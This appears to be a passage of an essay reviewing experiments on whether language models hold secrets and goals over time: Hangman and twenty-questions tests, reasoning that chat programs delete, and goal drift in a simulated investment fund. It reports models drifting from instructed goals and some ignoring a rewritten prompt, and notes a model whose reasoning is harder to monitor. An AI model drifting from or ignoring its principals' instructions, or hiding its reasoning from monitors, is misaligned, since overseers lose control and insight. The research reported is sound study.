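In a second game, the model is asked to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after about 41 questions on average. GPT-4o finished 13.5% of its games without a contradiction. Huang and colleagues take this as further evidence that the models never settle on an object.

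However, in another version they told GPT-4o the object before every question and gave it the correct rankings by size, weight and so on. It still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. Since it made that many mistakes even when given the answers, the game mostly measures something other than whether a model can keep an object in mind. The number game avoids this problem because answering a single question about a number from 1 to 10 is easy.

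### Hangman

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, used a game in which the model has to keep the same secret for several turns. The model chooses a word, and a simple program guesses letters. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation several times. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked it about five words that all fitted the letters so far, including the one it had revealed. To pass, the model had to answer "yes" to that word and "no" to the other four, without having given the word away earlier. In a second task, the model played a patient with a secret illness, and the program asked about symptoms.

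They also argued that an agent that sees only the conversation must fail at such games. Suppose the board shows "c _ t" and the player guesses "a". The right answer is yes if the secret word is "cat" and no if it is "cot". But the conversation is the same in both cases, so the agent will give the same answer, or the same odds of each answer. The secret word plays the same role here as the light in the T-maze.

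The proof assumes that the secret could have been either word while the conversation stayed the same. That assumption fails for a model that always chooses "cat", or one that derives its word from the player's opening message by a fixed rule. Either model would answer consistently throughout, and a player who didn't know the rule couldn't tell "cat" from "cot" until a guessed letter revealed which it was. The proof therefore shows that a model without private memory cannot keep a *free* choice, one that could have gone differently after exactly the same words, but it doesn't show that such a model has to fail at Hangman.

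In practice, the models did fail. Baldelli and colleagues ran 50 games for each combination of model and method. The table shows how often the model passed in each.

| Task | What the model could see | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman | The conversation | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Hangman | Also its own short notes | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| Hangman | Also all its earlier reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
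| Patient | The conversation | 2% | 26% | 12% | 14% |
| Patient | Also its own short notes | 70% | 96% | 18% | 56% |
| Patient | Also all its earlier reasoning | 66% | 54% | 16% | 82% |

The notes were a private text, usually under 100 tokens long, which the model rewrote every turn and the player never saw. They made Hangman easy for most of the models. Four existing memory systems scored no higher than 14% at Hangman. They were designed to store and retrieve facts from conversations, and the secret word had never appeared in the conversation.

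The notes helped less when the model had to decide for itself when to update them. Qwen3 with 32 billion weights then passed only 12% of Hangman games, compared with 92% when the program made it rewrite its notes every turn. The same model did badly when it played a patient, regardless of what it could see. At least without notes, it strongly tended to reveal the name of the illness, which is a different failure from forgetting it.

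### Reasoning within a reply and between replies

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Huang and colleagues tested such models on a magic trick. The player thinks of four numbers, repeats the sequence, then moves and removes numbers as instructed. The last number left always matches one set aside earlier. Most models without written reasoning almost never gave matching numbers, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, succeeded in all 150 trials. But it could have done this by choosing four numbers at the end and working through the whole trick then, so its success doesn't show that it had any numbers in mind when it first said it did.

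Hangman doesn't allow this, because the model has to answer guesses along the way. A reasoning model may well choose a word in its reasoning on the first turn and use it for the rest of that reply. But the usual chat programs delete the reasoning before the next turn. The remaining conversation shows that the model agreed to play but contains no record of the word.

Written reasoning may also become a less complete record of what a model works out. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, reports that the model's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs.

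A model that does more of its reasoning without writing it down can work out more before each reply, but it still can't carry a free choice over to the next reply unless the choice is recorded in the tokens. The model can repeat its unwritten reasoning later because that reasoning depends on the text, but chance enters only through the tokens. However, a model that is good at unwritten reasoning might be able to derive the same secret from the opening message every turn, and so pass the Hangman test without notes. An experimenter could check for this by starting many games with exactly the same words and seeing whether the secret was always the same.

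### Keeping to a goal under pressure

A model can reread a goal in its system prompt at every step, but it may still stop acting on that goal as the text gets longer.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model then received news and emails that favoured the other goal, such as a complaint from a pension fund about poor returns. None of them directly told it to change its goal.

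The researchers measured *goal drift* by comparing each run with one without such pressure. A model that put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% with it had a drift of 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profits. Also telling the model that this was its "one and only goal" removed most of the drift.

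In a harder version, the models had instructions to pursue profits first, as a means of cutting emissions later, and to switch once the fund reached a certain size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched almost perfectly even after 64 rounds of trading, or more than 90,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. The models were generally worse at selling the old shares than at buying the right new ones, so some of the drift was inaction.

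Tests by Arike and colleagues suggest that the models drifted by copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, not mainly because the goal was far back in the text. When the researchers replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. They then kept the messages to the model but replaced its past replies with nonsense. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies, and the models that had drifted most before tended to do so again. The correlations were mostly not statistically significant, so Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

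### Taking over another agent's drift

If models copy what they find in the record, it shouldn't matter much who produced the record. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with newer models in the same simulated fund. Under pressure alone, the newer models kept to the goal of maximising profits for 30 rounds with almost no drift, while GPT-4o mini drifted.

The researchers then let the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. The goal in the system prompt was still to maximise profits, but the record showed 30 rounds of increasingly green investment. Qwen3 with 235 billion weights and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally carried on in the same direction. Models that reasoned before acting were better at resisting the drift, though only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. When the record was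 longer and included a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 did so.

Not all of this was a change of goal. Many models put new money into profitable shares but didn't sell the green ones they had inherited. GPT-5 mini did this too with a less explicit prompt, but not when it was told clearly that the whole budget included existing shares. A person who takes over someone else's investments might also hesitate to sell them without being told to. In a second simulation, most of the models recovered from the earlier agent's mistakes when ordering patients in an emergency room, a task that leaves less doubt about what to do with earlier decisions.

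Even so, some of these models followed their goal reliably when their own record agreed with it but abandoned it when another agent's record conflicted with it. Bratman takes intentions to be more stable than this, since another agent's mistakes are not a good reason to reconsider. So some of the stability in the first experiment seems to have come from the record, where each sensible trade made the next one more likely.

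### Goals in a prompt and goals in a diary

Suppose a man forgets each day overnight and relies on a diary. The diary says he is saving for a trip to the coast, and every morning he reads this and puts some money aside. Most people would say the trip is his own goal, even though nothing in his brain preserves the plan while he sleeps. So a language model's goal may still be its own even if it is stored in a prompt or a notes file.

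The man wrote the entry himself, whereas a system prompt usually comes from someone else. This difference seems less important given that employees often adopt goals their employers give them, and that a model can write its own notes, as the Hangman players did.

What the agent does if the entry changes matters more. If someone altered the man's diary to say that he was saving for a motorbike, he might notice the strange handwriting or remember that he hates motorbikes. Menon and colleagues made a similar change after their models had spent 15 rounds maximising profits. They rewrote the system prompt to tell the models to minimise emissions, as if that had always been the instruction. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently went on maximising profits, although the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched.

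Neither response shows whose goal it was. The models that switched followed their new instructions, but a model that treated any goal in its prompt as its own would do the same. The models that didn't switch kept to a goal that the prompt no longer mentioned and that only the record of their own trades still indicated. This may not have been commitment, since the takeover experiment suggests that Qwen3, at least, would have done much the same with trades it hadn't made. Menon and colleagues couldn't tell whether these models had missed the change or had decided to ignore it. A more revealing test would be whether a model points out that its instructions no longer match what it has been doing and asks which to follow.

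The man also has wants that don't depend on the diary. In a language model, whatever lasts from one conversation to the next without a written record must be in the weights. Arike and colleagues noticed that their emails worked best when appealing to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to have. These tendencies are better candidates for the model's own goals, and the experiments with prompts didn't test them. But training built them into the weights, as it did the Sokoban network's goal, so the model didn't adopt them on one occasion and then keep them.

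A goal from a prompt can still guide a model as a purpose does. While the goal is in the model's context, it can lead the model to look up emissions data, sell one share or buy another, depending on the circumstances. Only the text lasts from one step to the next. If someone deleted the instruction but left the record, the model could probably infer the goal from its trades, as the man could infer from a row of deposits that he was saving for something. If someone deleted the record too, nothing of the goal would remain, because the task doesn't change the model's weights.
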